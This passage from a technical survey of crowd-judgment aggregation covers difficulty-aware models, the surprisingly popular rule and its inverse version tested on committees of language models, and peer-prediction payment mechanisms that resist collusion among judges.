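The formulas above assume a particular relationship between ability and difficulty. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright, 2016) assumes only that judges can be ranked by ability, that questions can be ranked by difficulty, and that every judge's accuracy on every question is between one half and 1. A higher-ranked judge is at least as accurate as a lower-ranked one on every question, and every judge is at least as accurate on an easier question as on a harder one. Within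 these limits, accuracy can take any value. GLAD is a special case of this model when its ability and easiness values are never negative.

To compare methods, Shah and colleagues use an error rate that weights each mistake by the judges' average squared edge on that question. Otherwise, mistakes on questions that nobody can answer would hide the differences between methods. In the running example, a mistake on an easy question has a weight of 0.64 and a mistake on a hard question has a weight of 0. This makes sense for comparing methods, but the weighted error rate doesn't measure how many hard questions the crowd got wrong, which also matters to someone who needs the answers.

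Shah and colleagues prove that even if the Dawid–Skene model holds, no method can guarantee a weighted error that falls faster than 1 divided by the average number of votes per question. Under the much more general ranking model, the best method comes within a logarithmic factor of this rate. Assuming that all questions are equally hard therefore saves few votes even when the assumption is correct, and it leads to errors when questions differ in difficulty.

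But the method in the proof searches over all possible rankings, and Shah and colleagues do not know an efficient way to do this. Their practical alternative randomly splits the questions into two halves, ranks the judges by how well their votes on one half fit the main pattern of agreement, and takes the top judges' majority vote on the other half. It chooses the number of top judges so that as many questions as possible have a clear winner. It does not need to estimate any judge's accuracy. The method is nearly optimal when each question has some probability of reducing every judge to guessing. For the full ranking model, its guaranteed error falls more slowly, with the square root of the number of votes.

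In one simulation, a few judges were right 90% of the time on every question, while the others matched them on half the questions and guessed on the rest. As the numbers of judges and questions grew, the weighted error of the practical method and of majority voting fell, but that of a leading method based on Dawid–Skene stayed constant. The practical method did worse than its competitors when votes were sparse or when there were fewer than about 200 judges and questions. Mandal and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it performed so poorly on their datasets, which had 10 to 164 judges.

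### Sorting questions by type

A single ranking of judges by accuracy cannot describe a group of historians and chemists, because neither profession is better on every question. Mandal and colleagues handle such cases by dividing the questions into two types and giving each judge a separate accuracy for each type. They call the types easy and hard, but a judge may be more accurate on the hard type.

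Mandal and colleagues sort the questions by difficulty before estimating any accuracy. For every pair of questions, their method computes how strongly the judges' votes on one go together with their votes on the other. If nearly all the judges who vote A on one question also vote A on another, both questions are probably easy. If the votes on a question don't go together with the votes on any other, it is probably hard. The method then gives each question a single score based on these relationships, and puts questions with above-average scores in one group and the rest in another. Any Dawid–Skene method can then estimate accuracies within each group. Mandal and colleagues prove that if every judge answers every question, the number of judges needed to sort all the questions correctly grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions.

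If judges beat chance on one type of question and fall below it by the same amount on the other, no single set of weights can beat chance on both types, but separate weights can. Choosing those weights requires knowing that the judges are misled on one type, which can't be determined from their votes alone. The proof for unknown accuracies therefore assumes that the average judge is better than chance on each type.

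Two of their datasets contained a complete set of real two-option votes. One, called Bluebird, has 39 judges and 108 questions, and the other, HC-TREC, has 10 judges and 1,000 questions. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for majority voting and three ways of estimating accuracies, with and without sorting:

| Method | Bluebird, unsorted | Bluebird, sorted | HC-TREC, unsorted | HC-TREC, sorted |
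|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 24.1 | 24.1 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Eigenvector ratios | 27.8 | 11.1 | 68.8 | 40.9 |
| Triangles of judges | 17.6 | 13.0 | 67.3 | 30.6 |
| Gradient descent | 25.9 | 13.0 | 30.8 | 40.8 |

Sorting helped all three methods on Bluebird. On HC-TREC, two of them got more than two thirds of the questions wrong without sorting, so reversing all their answers would have made them more accurate. Sorting corrected this, but only one of the three sorted methods beat majority voting, and gradient descent got ten points worse. Mandal and colleagues list the change for gradient descent as a gain of zero.

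Their other four datasets are weaker evidence. Many votes were missing, so they used the answer key to divide the questions into an easier and a harder half, measured each judge's accuracy on each half, and simulated the missing votes from these accuracies. This procedure itself builds two types of question into the completed data.

### Tests on human data

Researchers can use votes to test directly whether accuracy varies between questions. Burrell (2023) did this for several crowdsourced datasets in the doctoral thesis *Simulation-Based Approaches for Evaluating Information Elicitation Mechanisms and Information Aggregation Algorithms*, using randomization tests. Such a test reassigns the observed errors at random, in a way that would make no difference if all questions were alike, and checks whether the real errors are more concentrated on particular questions than the reassigned ones.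 Burrell and Grant Schoenebeck concluded from this work that a constant accuracy for each worker is implausible in real data.

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, asked which models can reproduce the votes that people actually cast. In their most general model, a judge gets a question right with probability

λ + (1 − λ) / (1 + e^(−δ(a − b)))

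where λ is the probability of guessing correctly, b is the question's difficulty, and δ, its discrimination, controls how sharply the question separates strong judges from weak ones. Each judge has two values of the ability a, one for questions whose answer is yes and one for questions whose answer is no. Setting λ and b to 0 and δ to 1 for every question gives Dawid–Skene. To exclude the reversed solution, Han and colleagues require that every judge be more likely to say yes when the answer is yes than when it is no, before difficulty enters. Difficulty is subtracted from ability here, so when λ is small, accuracy can fall below one half on a very hard question. GLAD does not allow this.

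Han and colleagues fitted seven versions of the model to two datasets. In one, five dentists had examined about 4,000 X-rays for tooth decay. In the other, nearly 200 online workers had each judged some of about 3,000 sentence pairs, deciding whether one sentence implies the other. They then used each fitted model to simulate new votes and compared these with the real ones, much as the table of nine-judge votes above does.

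Dawid–Skene failed this check on the dentists' ratings. In both datasets it predicted too many questions with a middling number of yes votes, so the real votes varied more from question to question than a constant accuracy allows. The version with difficulty, discrimination and two abilities per judge predicted held-out ratings best in both datasets. Adding difficulty alone was not enough, since versions with one ability per dentist did substantially worse than those with two. The dentists evidently differed in how readily they reported decay as well as in how well they could see it. No version reproduced the ratings of the sentence pairs well, which Han and colleagues attribute to the many workers who gave few ratings or careless ones.

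These checks show that the models with difficulty describe the votes better. They do not show whether the resulting answers are more often correct, which requires an answer key. Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, had one. They asked 376 people to rate the probability of each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, and compared many ways of combining the ratings:

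| Method | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen person | about 62% |
| Majority vote | about 70% |
| Average of 100 ratings | about 75% |
| Average of the log-odds of the ratings | about 77% |
| The same, after correcting each person's ratings with 600 known answers | about 82% |
| Model of each person's ratings, fitted without an answer key | about 83% |

If errors had been independent given the true answer, a majority of a hundred people with 62% accuracy would have been right about 99% of the time. Instead, the majority's accuracy leveled off near 70% with about ten ratings per claim. The formula for the accuracy ceiling implies that most people leaned toward the wrong answer on roughly three claims in ten.

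The most accurate method in the table extends Dawid–Skene to probability ratings. It alternates between estimating how often each person gives each rating to true and to false claims, and estimating how likely each claim is to be true. It does not model difficulty, yet it beat the majority by 13 points. The people whose ratings it weighted most heavily must therefore have been right about many claims that misled the majority. On such claims, weighting judges by their record can exceed the accuracy ceiling for simple majorities.

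It is less clear how much the probability ratings contributed to this. Stinson and colleagues write that their model clearly outperformed Dawid–Skene applied to yes-or-no versions of the same ratings, but the significance labels on the accompanying chart indicate the opposite.

The model's probabilities were overconfident, as expected if ratings are correlated given the true answer. Adding the ratings' log-odds, which is correct for independent and well-calibrated judges, was also highly overconfident. Averaging the log-odds, which treats everyone as having the same evidence, was underconfident. Stinson and colleagues attribute the dependence to the limited pool of facts that people draw on. Differences in difficulty would produce the same pattern, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

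They doubt that modeling the dependence between people is practical when any two people have rated few of the same claims. Instead, they used a small answer key of no more than 100 claims to learn how far off a method's probabilities were, then corrected its probabilities for new claims. On 950 other claims, the corrected probabilities closely matched how often the claims were true.

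## Using what judges expect other judges to say

A crowd that is right and a crowd misled by the question can cast exactly the same votes. One way to tell them apart is to also ask each judge what share of the other judges will choose each answer. These predictions are second-order information, meaning information about how other judges answer. In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a simple rule in Nature that uses the predictions to choose the surprisingly popular answer, the one that gets more votes than the judges predicted.

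### A question that most people get wrong

McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, a doctoral thesis that largely reproduces the Nature paper, explains the rule with the statements "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania" and "Columbia is the capital of South Carolina". Most people say yes to both, but the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg. People who say yes to Philadelphia probably know only that it is a large, historic city in the state, and they expect almost everyone to say yes. People who say no probably know about Harrisburg, but they also expect most others to say yes. Fewer people therefore say yes than predicted, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer. For Columbia, more people say yes than predicted, so the rule and the majority both choose "yes".

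McCoy's numerical version shows how people form their predictions. Suppose everyone knows that 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 67% would say yes if it were not. Everyone also starts out 58% sure that it is the capital. By Bayes' rule, people whose evidence points to "yes" become 67% sure of "yes", and people whose evidence points to "no" become 83% sure of "no". Nobody knows which of the two vote shares applies, so each person averages them, weighted by these probabilities. A yes voter expects 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 67% = 86% of people to say yes, and a no voter expects 1/6 × 95% + 5/6 × 67% = 72%. The average prediction is 2/3 × 86% + 1/3 × 72% = 81%. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, only 67% actually say yes, which is less than predicted, so "no" wins.

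The Columbia question can produce identical votes and identical confidence, as a suitable choice of numbers shows:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability that the statement is true | 58% | 33% |
| Yes votes if it is true | 95% | 67% |
| Yes votes if it is false | 67% | 17% |
| Confidence of yes voters and no voters | 67% and 83% | 67% and 83% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
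| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

An organizer who sees only votes and confidence has to give both questions the same answer and gets one of them wrong. More generally, McCoy proves that for any pattern of votes and stated probabilities from ideally rational judges, and for any possible answer, there is a model in which the judges produce that pattern and that answer is correct.

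### Why the correct answer beats the predictions

The theorem behind the rule covers questions with two possible answers, A and B, and an unlimited number of judges. The judges share starting probabilities and know what share of the votes each answer would get if A were correct and if B were correct. Each judge receives private evidence that is independent of the other judges' evidence given the correct answer. Under these conditions, the correct answer gets a larger share of the votes than the judges predict on average, unless everyone votes for it.

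Evidence for A turns up more often when A is correct, so A's vote share is higher when A is correct than when B is. Every judge's prediction of A's vote share is an average of these two possible shares. If A is correct, the actual share is the higher of the two, so the average prediction falls below it. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) gives the same argument for why the rule works.

If each judge's evidence simply favors A or B, the rule is equivalent to a vote with a movable threshold. Let m be A's vote share averaged over all the possible cases, each weighted by its probability. Let g_A be the share that an A voter predicts for A, and g_B the share that a B voter predicts. Judges' predictions are right on average over the cases, so m × g_A + (1 − m) × g_B = m. If A's actual share is f, it follows that

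f − average prediction = (f − m) × (1 − g_A + g_B)

The last factor is positive, so A is surprisingly popular exactly when f exceeds m. Majority voting always sets the threshold at one half, while the surprisingly popular rule sets it at 83% yes votes for Philadelphia and 33% for Columbia.

Real judges do not carry out these calculations, but the rule tolerates some departures from them. Suppose people predict only the vote they would expect if their own answer were correct. Those who are right then predict the vote accurately, and those who are wrong underestimate the vote for the correct answer, so it still gets more votes than predicted on average. Evidence also suggests that people's predictions depend on their own answers, as the theory requires. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, cite a study that asked students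 whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who agreed expected 61% of other students to agree, and those who refused expected 30%.

### Results on hard and misleading questions

Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 items. They asked three groups of people about the 50 state capitals, asked online workers 80 general-knowledge questions, showed dermatologists 80 images of skin lesions, and had art professionals and laypeople each judge the prices of 90 artworks. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 210 items for which judges also gave their confidence, it made 30.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 21.1% fewer than confidence-weighted voting.

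These gains should come from misleading questions, since neither votes nor predictions contain anything useful when judges can only guess. The questions about state capitals allow a check, because a merely hard question would produce a wrong majority in some groups and not in others. For a number of states, the majority was wrong in all three groups. The surprisingly popular rule also got a few states wrong in each group, but not the same ones, so its errors look more like chance than the majority's, which come from the questions themselves. On the capitals, the rule made 48% fewer errors than majority voting.

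The rule made only 14% fewer errors on the general-knowledge questions. The average prediction was within ten percentage points of an even split for 81% of these questions, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. When people have little idea how others will vote, the threshold stays close to one half and the rule seldom overturns a majority.

The artworks show how individually reasonable judgments can mislead a crowd. Judges decided whether each work was worth more than $30,000, and most assumed, sensibly, that expensive works are rare. Voting counts that shared assumption once per judge, which biases the verdict toward low prices. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 artwork above $30,000, but the majority of professionals had only a 10% chance. The surprisingly popular rule removed this bias by lowering the share of votes needed for an "expensive"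 verdict from 50% to about 25%.

### When judges do not know how hard the question is

Ai and colleagues count the Nature paper among the works whose basic assumption, that judges' answers are independent given the true answer, fails when questions differ in difficulty. How much this matters depends on where the predictions come from. When people predict the vote on the Philadelphia question itself, the theorem requires independence only for that question, so it makes no difference that other questions are easier.

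But it also needs the judges to know what the vote would look like under each answer. They may not, if they cannot tell whether the question in front of them is an easy, hard or misleading one. Suppose dermatologists vote on whether a skin lesion is harmless (A) or malignant (B), and four kinds of lesion are equally common. A dermatologist whose own impression is "harmless" gives that answer a probability of 66% and predicts that 75% of colleagues will agree. One whose impression is "malignant" gives "harmless" a probability of 27% and predicts 36% of votes for it. In a large crowd the results are:

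| Kind of lesion | Votes for harmless | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously harmless | 95% | 73% | Harmless |
| Harmless but unclear | 60% | 59% | Harmless |
| Obviously malignant | 10% | 40% | Malignant |
| Malignant but deceptive | 70% | 63% | Harmless (wrong) |

Like majority voting, the rule fails on the deceptive lesions. "Harmless" gets 59% of the votes on average over the four kinds of lesion, but 70% on the deceptive ones. Anyone who knew the percentages for all four kinds could tell from a 70% share that a lesion was deceptive, but the rule only compares the share with a single threshold.

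Unknown difficulty can also make the rule worse than majority voting. If the four percentages were 95% and 55% for harmless lesions and 45% for both kinds of malignant ones, no lesion would be misleading, and the majority of a large crowd would always be right. But the average share for "harmless" would be 60%, so the rule would classify an unclear harmless lesion, with 55% "harmless" votes, as malignant.

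If the cases for A and B mirror each other, the threshold is one half and the rule is the same as majority voting. This happens in the running example, where half the questions are easy and half are hard, if the judges know nothing else about the question. The rule then has the same 75% ceiling as majority voting. It can do better only if judges know something about the vote on the particular question.

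Researchers who work with language models often estimate judges' predictions instead of asking for them. Over many questions, they measure how often judge i gives each answer when judge j gives a particular one, and treat this frequency as judge j's prediction. These estimates include the correlation that difficulty produces. In the running example, two judges agree on 66% of the questions, compared with 58% if their errors were independent, so after a 7–2 vote the predicted share for the majority's answer is 59% instead of 54%. However, if the judges are equally accurate and the options are in random order, the threshold for choosing an answer is half the votes at any level of agreement, so the correlation doesn't change which answer is chosen. The larger problem is that an average over many questions cannot reflect what people know about a particular one, such as the question about Philadelphia.

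### Reconstructing the possible votes

The surprisingly popular rule compares the actual vote with the average prediction. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, use the predictions to work out what the votes would have been under each possible answer. In their version for two answers, the organizer collects everyone's vote and then asks two judges who voted differently for their confidence and their prediction. For Philadelphia, let u be the share of yes votes if the statement is true and v the share if it is false. The yes voter gives "yes" a probability of 2/3 and predicts a share of 6/7 (86%), and the no voter gives it 1/6 and predicts 5/7 (71%):

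(2/3)u + (1/3)v = 6/7

(1/6)u + (5/6)v = 5/7

The solution is u = 20/21, or about 95%, and v = 2/3. The actual share of yes votes is 2/3, so the statement is false.

Chen and colleagues' main procedure uses probabilities instead of votes and works for any number of answers, provided at least as many judges make predictions as there are answers. This extends the original approach, in which several answers can get more votes than predicted when there are more than two options. They also show that the procedure still works when predictions are biased on average, as long as the bias is small compared with the differences between the possible votes.

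Chen and colleagues allow the judges' information to be correlated, but once the answer is fixed, each judge's information must be nearly independent of everyone else's, apart from a bounded number of people. They warn that this is implausible when everyone follows the same few news sources. Difficulty that affects every judge breaks the condition in the same way. In the first lesion example, their equations give vote shares for "harmless" of 110% if the lesion is harmless and 8% if it is malignant. The 70% that a deceptive lesion receives is closer to 110%, so the procedure also picks the wrong answer. The organizer can at least tell from the impossible 110% that two possible votes are too few to explain the predictions.

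The same theory can address this by treating the four kinds of lesion as four possible answers. The votes are then independent once the kind is fixed, and each kind has its own vote share. But the equations need four judges whose beliefs about the four kinds are linearly independent, and the example has only two kinds of judge. For the method to work, some dermatologists would need further evidence, such as a partial ability to recognize deceptive lesions.

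Chen and colleagues tested their procedure on 199 participants at the National University of Singapore, who estimated the prices of 20 digital artworks in four ranges. The procedure's average error was 1.25 ranges, compared with 1.50 for choosing the range that participants considered most probable on average. But it found the exact range for only five of the 20, the number expected from random guessing. To compare it with the surprisingly popular rule, they merged the ranges into low and high. Their procedure was right on twelve artworks and the rule on ten, a difference that chance could easily produce.

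### A statistical model of votes and predictions

The surprisingly popular rule returns an answer without a probability, and it treats a narrow gap between votes and predictions the same as a wide one. McCoy and Prelec turned the idea into a statistical model that estimates how likely each answer is. For a question with two answers, the model has three unknown numbers besides the correct answer: the starting probability that the judges share, the chance that a judge receives evidence for A if A is correct, and the chance of receiving it if B is correct. The model requires only that evidence for A be more common when A is correct than when B is, so most judges may receive evidence for the wrong answer.

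Each judge in the model applies Bayes' rule, votes for the more probable answer and predicts the other votes, with some random error in the predictions. Fitting the model gives more weight to combinations of the unknown values that make the observed votes and predictions more likely. The probability that A is correct is the total weight of the combinations in which A is correct. On the 490 items, the model was about as accurate as the surprisingly popular rule but had a lower Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the truth.

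A version of McCoy and Prelec's model for many questions also estimates each judge's expertise, defined as the chance of receiving the correct evidence. Unlike Dawid–Skene, the model does not assume a link between the correct answer and the consensus. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model of Crowd Wisdom*, the version published in Management Science, presents this as its main difference from earlier models of this type.

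The model estimates separate numbers for every question, so it can handle questions that differ in difficulty. But it still assumes that a question has only two possible vote shares, one for each answer. Under this assumption, A's vote share is always below its average when B is correct. The model therefore can't account for the deceptive lesion, where B is correct and A's vote share is above its average.

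### The inverse surprisingly popular rule

The original theorem assumes an unlimited number of judges who differ only in the evidence they happen to receive. A committee of four language models is small, and its members differ in ability. For such groups, *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) shows that some loss is unavoidable even with second-order information, compared with an aggregator who knows how the judges' answers relate to the truth. Ai and colleagues found that the surprisingly popular rule with estimated predictions can be worse than majority voting in this setting, and proposed a reversed version. It works as follows:

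1. Shuffle the options of every question and collect the answers of N judges to many questions.
2. For every pair of judges, estimate P(A_i = s | A_j = a), the frequency with which judge i answers s when judge j answers a. No answer key is necessary.
3. On the question to be decided, take each judge j's actual answer a_j and look up what judge i would be expected to answer if j had given a different answer. With K options there are K − 1 other answers to average over.
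4. Average this over all the judges other than i to get the expected support of judge i for option s:

   E(s, i) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ_{j≠i} 1/(K − 1) × Σ_{a≠a_j} P(A_i = s | A_j = a)

5. Add up the expected support for each option over all the judges, subtract it from the actual number of votes, and choose the option with the largest difference.

The ordinary rule would use P(A_i = s | A_j = a_j), the expectation given the answer that judge j really gave.

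In an example from Ai and colleagues, two of four judges are always right and the other two guess between two options. If both guessers are wrong, the vote is 2–2. Under the ordinary rule, the expected vote for the correct option is 2⅓. It gets only two, so the rule selects the wrong option. Under the inverse rule, the expected vote is 1⅔, so two votes is more than expected and the rule selects the correct option.

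With two options in random order, both rules are weighted votes. The agreement score for two judges is twice the share of questions on which they give the same answer, minus 1. A judge's average score with all the other judges, c, is 0 for a judge who guesses and grows with accuracy if errors are independent. The inverse rule gives the judge a weight of 1 + c and the ordinary rule a weight of 1 − c, so agreeing more with the others raises a judge's weight under the inverse rule and lowers it under the ordinary rule. In the example, c is 1/3 for the perfect judges and 0 for the guessers.

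Ai and colleagues prove that the correct option's expected lead is largest under the inverse rule, smaller under majority voting and smallest under the ordinary rule. The lead is the number of votes for the correct option minus the rule's predicted number, which for majority voting is N/K for every option. They first prove this for judges who are independent given the true answer, then extend it to questions of varying difficulty, where accuracy follows their logistic formula and judges are independent given the question.

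A rule can give the correct option a larger expected lead without being more accurate. In the running example with nine equally accurate judges, the correct option's expected lead is 2.4 votes under the inverse rule, 1.8 under majority voting and 1.2 under the ordinary rule. But c is the same for every judge, so each rule weights the judges equally and all three always choose the same answer.

The rankings can even be opposite when correlation has a source other than shared difficulty. Suppose two judges are copies of the same program, which always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time. Two other judges are right 80% of the time, independently of each other and of the copies. The copies agree with each other so often that the inverse rule gives them the larger weights, and it sides with them whenever the vote is 2–2. The results are:

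| Rule | Expected lead of the correct option | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse surprisingly popular | 1.0 | 60% |
| Majority voting, ties broken at random | 0.8 | 72% |
| Ordinary surprisingly popular | 0.6 | 83% |

This example falls outside the theorem, which assumes that one level of easiness applies to all the judges. The example shows that the inverse rule treats agreement as a sign of competence, so it can reward judges for making the same mistakes.

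### Tests with language models

Ai and colleagues tested the rules with eight language models released in 2024 and early 2025, a stronger and a weaker one from each of four developers. Choosing one model per developer gives 16 possible committees of four. On UltraFeedback, the models picked the better chatbot response in each of 56,380 usable pairs. On MMLU, they answered 109,820 usable exam-style questions with four options each. On data from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, they predicted in 11,785 cases whether a woman would listen to the next message.

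The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the committee of the four stronger models. Ai and colleagues estimated the accuracies used in the log-odds weights either from agreement between models or from the inverse rule's answers, and both methods gave the same results for this committee.

| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 72.2 | 89.3 | 85.2 |
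| Ordinary surprisingly popular | 72.3 | 88.3 | 84.6 |
| Inverse surprisingly popular | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.1 | 90.1 | 85.5 |
| Log-odds weights | 73.7 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| Best single model | 73.1 | 91.0 | 85.3 |

Across 16 committees and three datasets, the inverse rule beat majority voting in 46 of 48 cases. It also won all 18 tests on committees that combined two models from each of two developers, where shared errors were more likely. The log-odds weights usually did even better, so the main use of second-order information here was to estimate accuracy.

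With four judges and two options, the inverse rule can differ from majority voting only when the vote is 2–2. No weight exceeds 2, so one judge cannot outvote three others whose weights are at least 1. In simulations by Ai and colleagues, with independent judges of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy, the inverse rule was right on 90.5% of two-option questions and majority voting on 85.1%. The ordinary rule, which breaks every tie the opposite way, was right on 79.9%. With ten options, the gap between the inverse rule and majority voting shrank to one percentage point.

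The real data do not follow this pattern consistently. On MMLU the ordinary rule did worse than majority voting for all 16 committees, as the theorem would suggest, but on UltraFeedback it did better for 15 of them. One of those 15 scored 72.07% with the ordinary rule, 72.09% with the inverse rule and 69.89% with majority voting. Two rules that break ties in opposite ways cannot both beat random tie-breaking if the options are symmetric.

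Position bias may explain the discrepancy. Ai and colleagues report that some of the weaker models strongly favored one position whatever the options were. On the ARMMAN data, GPT-3.5 chose option A 76% of the time and the smaller Qwen model chose it 21% of the time. If a model favors A, the expected vote for A is higher under both rules, so they lean toward B in a tie, which corrects the bias. Part of the measured gain over majority voting may come from this correction, which is unrelated to accuracy or difficulty.

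On MMLU, the best single model, GPT-4o, scored 91.0%, while the best rule for combining it with the other three models scored 90.4%. Ai and colleagues exclude this comparison as unfair because finding the best model requires an answer key. But a key for a few hundred questions could often be enough to identify a clearly superior model.

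## Paying judges by comparing their answers

Combining answers is useful only if the judges look at the questions. An online worker who earns a fixed fee per image can save time by calling every image harmless, and a student grading classmates' essays can give them all the same grade. An organizer with an answer key could pay for correct answers. Peer prediction instead pays judges by comparing their answers with those of other judges. Peer prediction depends on the correlation between judges, which also reflects how the questions differ.

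The simplest scheme pays two judges whenever they agree, but two judges who always say "yes" would then earn the maximum without reading anything.

### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed subtracting the agreement that judges would reach anyway. In the simplest version, two judges each answer several questions, at least one of them in common. A judge earns a point for agreeing with the other judge on the shared question, and loses a point if their answer to a second question matches the other judge's answer to a third. Judges who always say "yes" gain and lose a point, so they earn nothing. Judges who toss coins also earn nothing on average.

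Suppose the correct answer is "yes" on a share P of the questions, and two honest judges have accuracy x on every question. Their expected pay is

2 × (2x − 1)² × P × (1 − P)

The formula printed in the paper lacks the factor of 2, which does not affect the paper's conclusions. With balanced answers and 80% accuracy, the judges agree on 68% of shared questions and on 50% of pairs of different questions, so they earn 0.18 on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest effort is an equilibrium, meaning that no judge gains by changing strategy alone, and that no other equilibrium pays more.

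Exact agreement is a poor basis for paying judges when there are more than two options. If one grader gives an essay 2 points out of 5, another grader is more likely than usual to give it a 2, but also more likely to give it a 1. Graders can then earn more than they would by grading honestly if they agree to report 1 whenever they think the essay deserves a 1 or a 2. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) checked 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses had given one another on 104 questions. The condition that makes exact agreement safe from this kind of manipulation held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

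Their correlated agreement mechanism rewards any pair of answers that occurs together more often than chance. For every pair of options i and j, it uses

Δ(i, j) = P(the judges answer i and j on the same question) − P(i) × P(j)

A pair of answers to the shared question earns a point if Δ(i, j) is positive, and a pair of answers to two different questions loses a point if Δ(i, j) is positive. On average, honest judges earn the sum of all the positive values of Δ. Any other strategy also earns a sum of values of Δ, but that sum may leave out positive values or include negative ones, so it cannot be larger. A judge who gives the same answer to everything earns zero on average, because each row and column of Δ adds up to zero. If the organizer does not know Δ, they can split the questions in half, estimate Δ from the judges' answers in each half, and score each half with the estimate from the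 other.

### Questions that look alike beforehand

Both proofs assume that every question is an independent draw from the same distribution, and that judges cannot tell questions apart before working on them. Shnayder and colleagues use this assumption to rule out strategies that change from question to question. If the questions are interchangeable and each judge sees them in a random order, a judge who switches strategies earns the same on average as one who uses a single mixture of them throughout.

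*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) acknowledges that requiring questions to be similar is, in a sense, a stronger assumption than single-question methods make. This assumption is still standard, and the models in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) and *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) both make it.

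Judges who see questions in the same order can coordinate their answers even if the questions are identical. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, gives an example for a mechanism that pays judges according to the determinants of tables of their joint answers. Two judges who always know the correct answers to four yes-or-no questions earn 1/4 on average if they are honest. If both ignore the questions and answer yes, no, yes, no, they earn 1. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but not the best-paid one. Shuffling the questions separately for each judge would prevent this, since neither would know which questions the other was answering "yes". Shuffling doesn't help if judges can use the questions themselves to coordinate.

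### Answering by type

Suppose a set of questions is split evenly between two visible types. "Yes" is correct for 90% of the first type and 10% of the second. Judges who read a question carefully are right 80% of the time, whatever the correct answer is.

Two judges could skip the reading and say "yes" to the first type and "no" to the second. They would agree on every shared question. On two different questions they would agree half the time, because each says "yes" to half of the questions. Their pay would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while honest judges earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18.

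A judge can gain by answering by type without conspiring with the others. If one judge answers by type and the other is honest, they agree on 74% of shared questions, and the pay is 0.24. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium here. When the other judges are honest, a judge would need an accuracy above 90% to earn more by being honest than by answering by type.

A judge who answers by type is right 90% of the time, which is more often than an honest judge. But these answers give the organizer no information beyond the type itself, so a hundred such judges together are no more accurate than one. The majority of nine honest judges would be right 98% of the time if their errors were independent on each question.

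The organizer can fix this by comparing answers only within a type. Judges who answer by type then always agree, whether on the same question or on different ones, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Honest judges say "yes" to 74% of the first type, so they agree on two different questions of that type 61.5% of the time and earn about 0.06. The second type gives the same result. Honesty is now the best strategy, but honest judges earn about a third as much as before, so the organizer has to scale up the payments to make careful reading worthwhile.

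This requires the organizer to see the same types as the judges. In peer grading, students may notice an essay's length or formatting, which no one recorded. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that if judges can observe such easily seen features as well as the quality they are supposed to assess, no mechanism that uses only their reports, without knowing how those features are distributed, can guarantee that honest reporting earns the most.

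Gao and colleagues propose having trusted evaluators, such as teaching assistants, check a random sample. Judges earn a reward for matching the trusted evaluation on checked items and a fixed amount on the rest. Gao and colleagues prove that, under a condition met by all the applicable peer-prediction mechanisms they know of, this approach needs fewer checks than combining checks with peer prediction.

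Their main model uses features that judges can observe with little effort and that have nothing to do with quality. The types in the example, however, do predict the correct answer. Answering by type matches a perfect check 90% of the time, compared with 80% for honest judges, so rewarding matches with the check would still favor answering by type. The organizer would also have to subtract the matches that the type alone explains.

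### A mechanism for questions of different types

Comparing within types is also difficult if each judge answers only one question of each type. On a map service, a visitor might say whether a restaurant is noisy, whether it serves wine and whether a wheelchair can get in. Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, designed a version of correlated agreement for such cases. (This is a different Mandal from the one whose method sorts questions by difficulty.)

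They first show that giving each question its own Δ isn't enough if the mechanism is otherwise unchanged. In an example with three questions, honest judges lose about 0.08 points on average, but if one of them always gives the same answer, the pay is about 0.15.

Their solution changes the baseline. For a shared question b, the mechanism uses

Δ_b(i, j) = P_b(i, j) − average of P_s(i) × P_t(j) over all pairs of other questions s and t

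Here P_b(i, j) is the probability that two honest judges answer i and j on question b, and P_s(i) is the probability that a judge answers i on question s. The mechanism pays and deducts points as before, according to whether Δ_b is positive for a pair of answers. The baseline now matches the deduction because both come from other questions.

If Δ_b is symmetric and never exactly zero, no pair of strategies pays more than answering honestly, and giving the same answer to every question pays strictly less. With enough judges per question, the first guarantee holds approximately even if the organizer estimates the probabilities from the answers.

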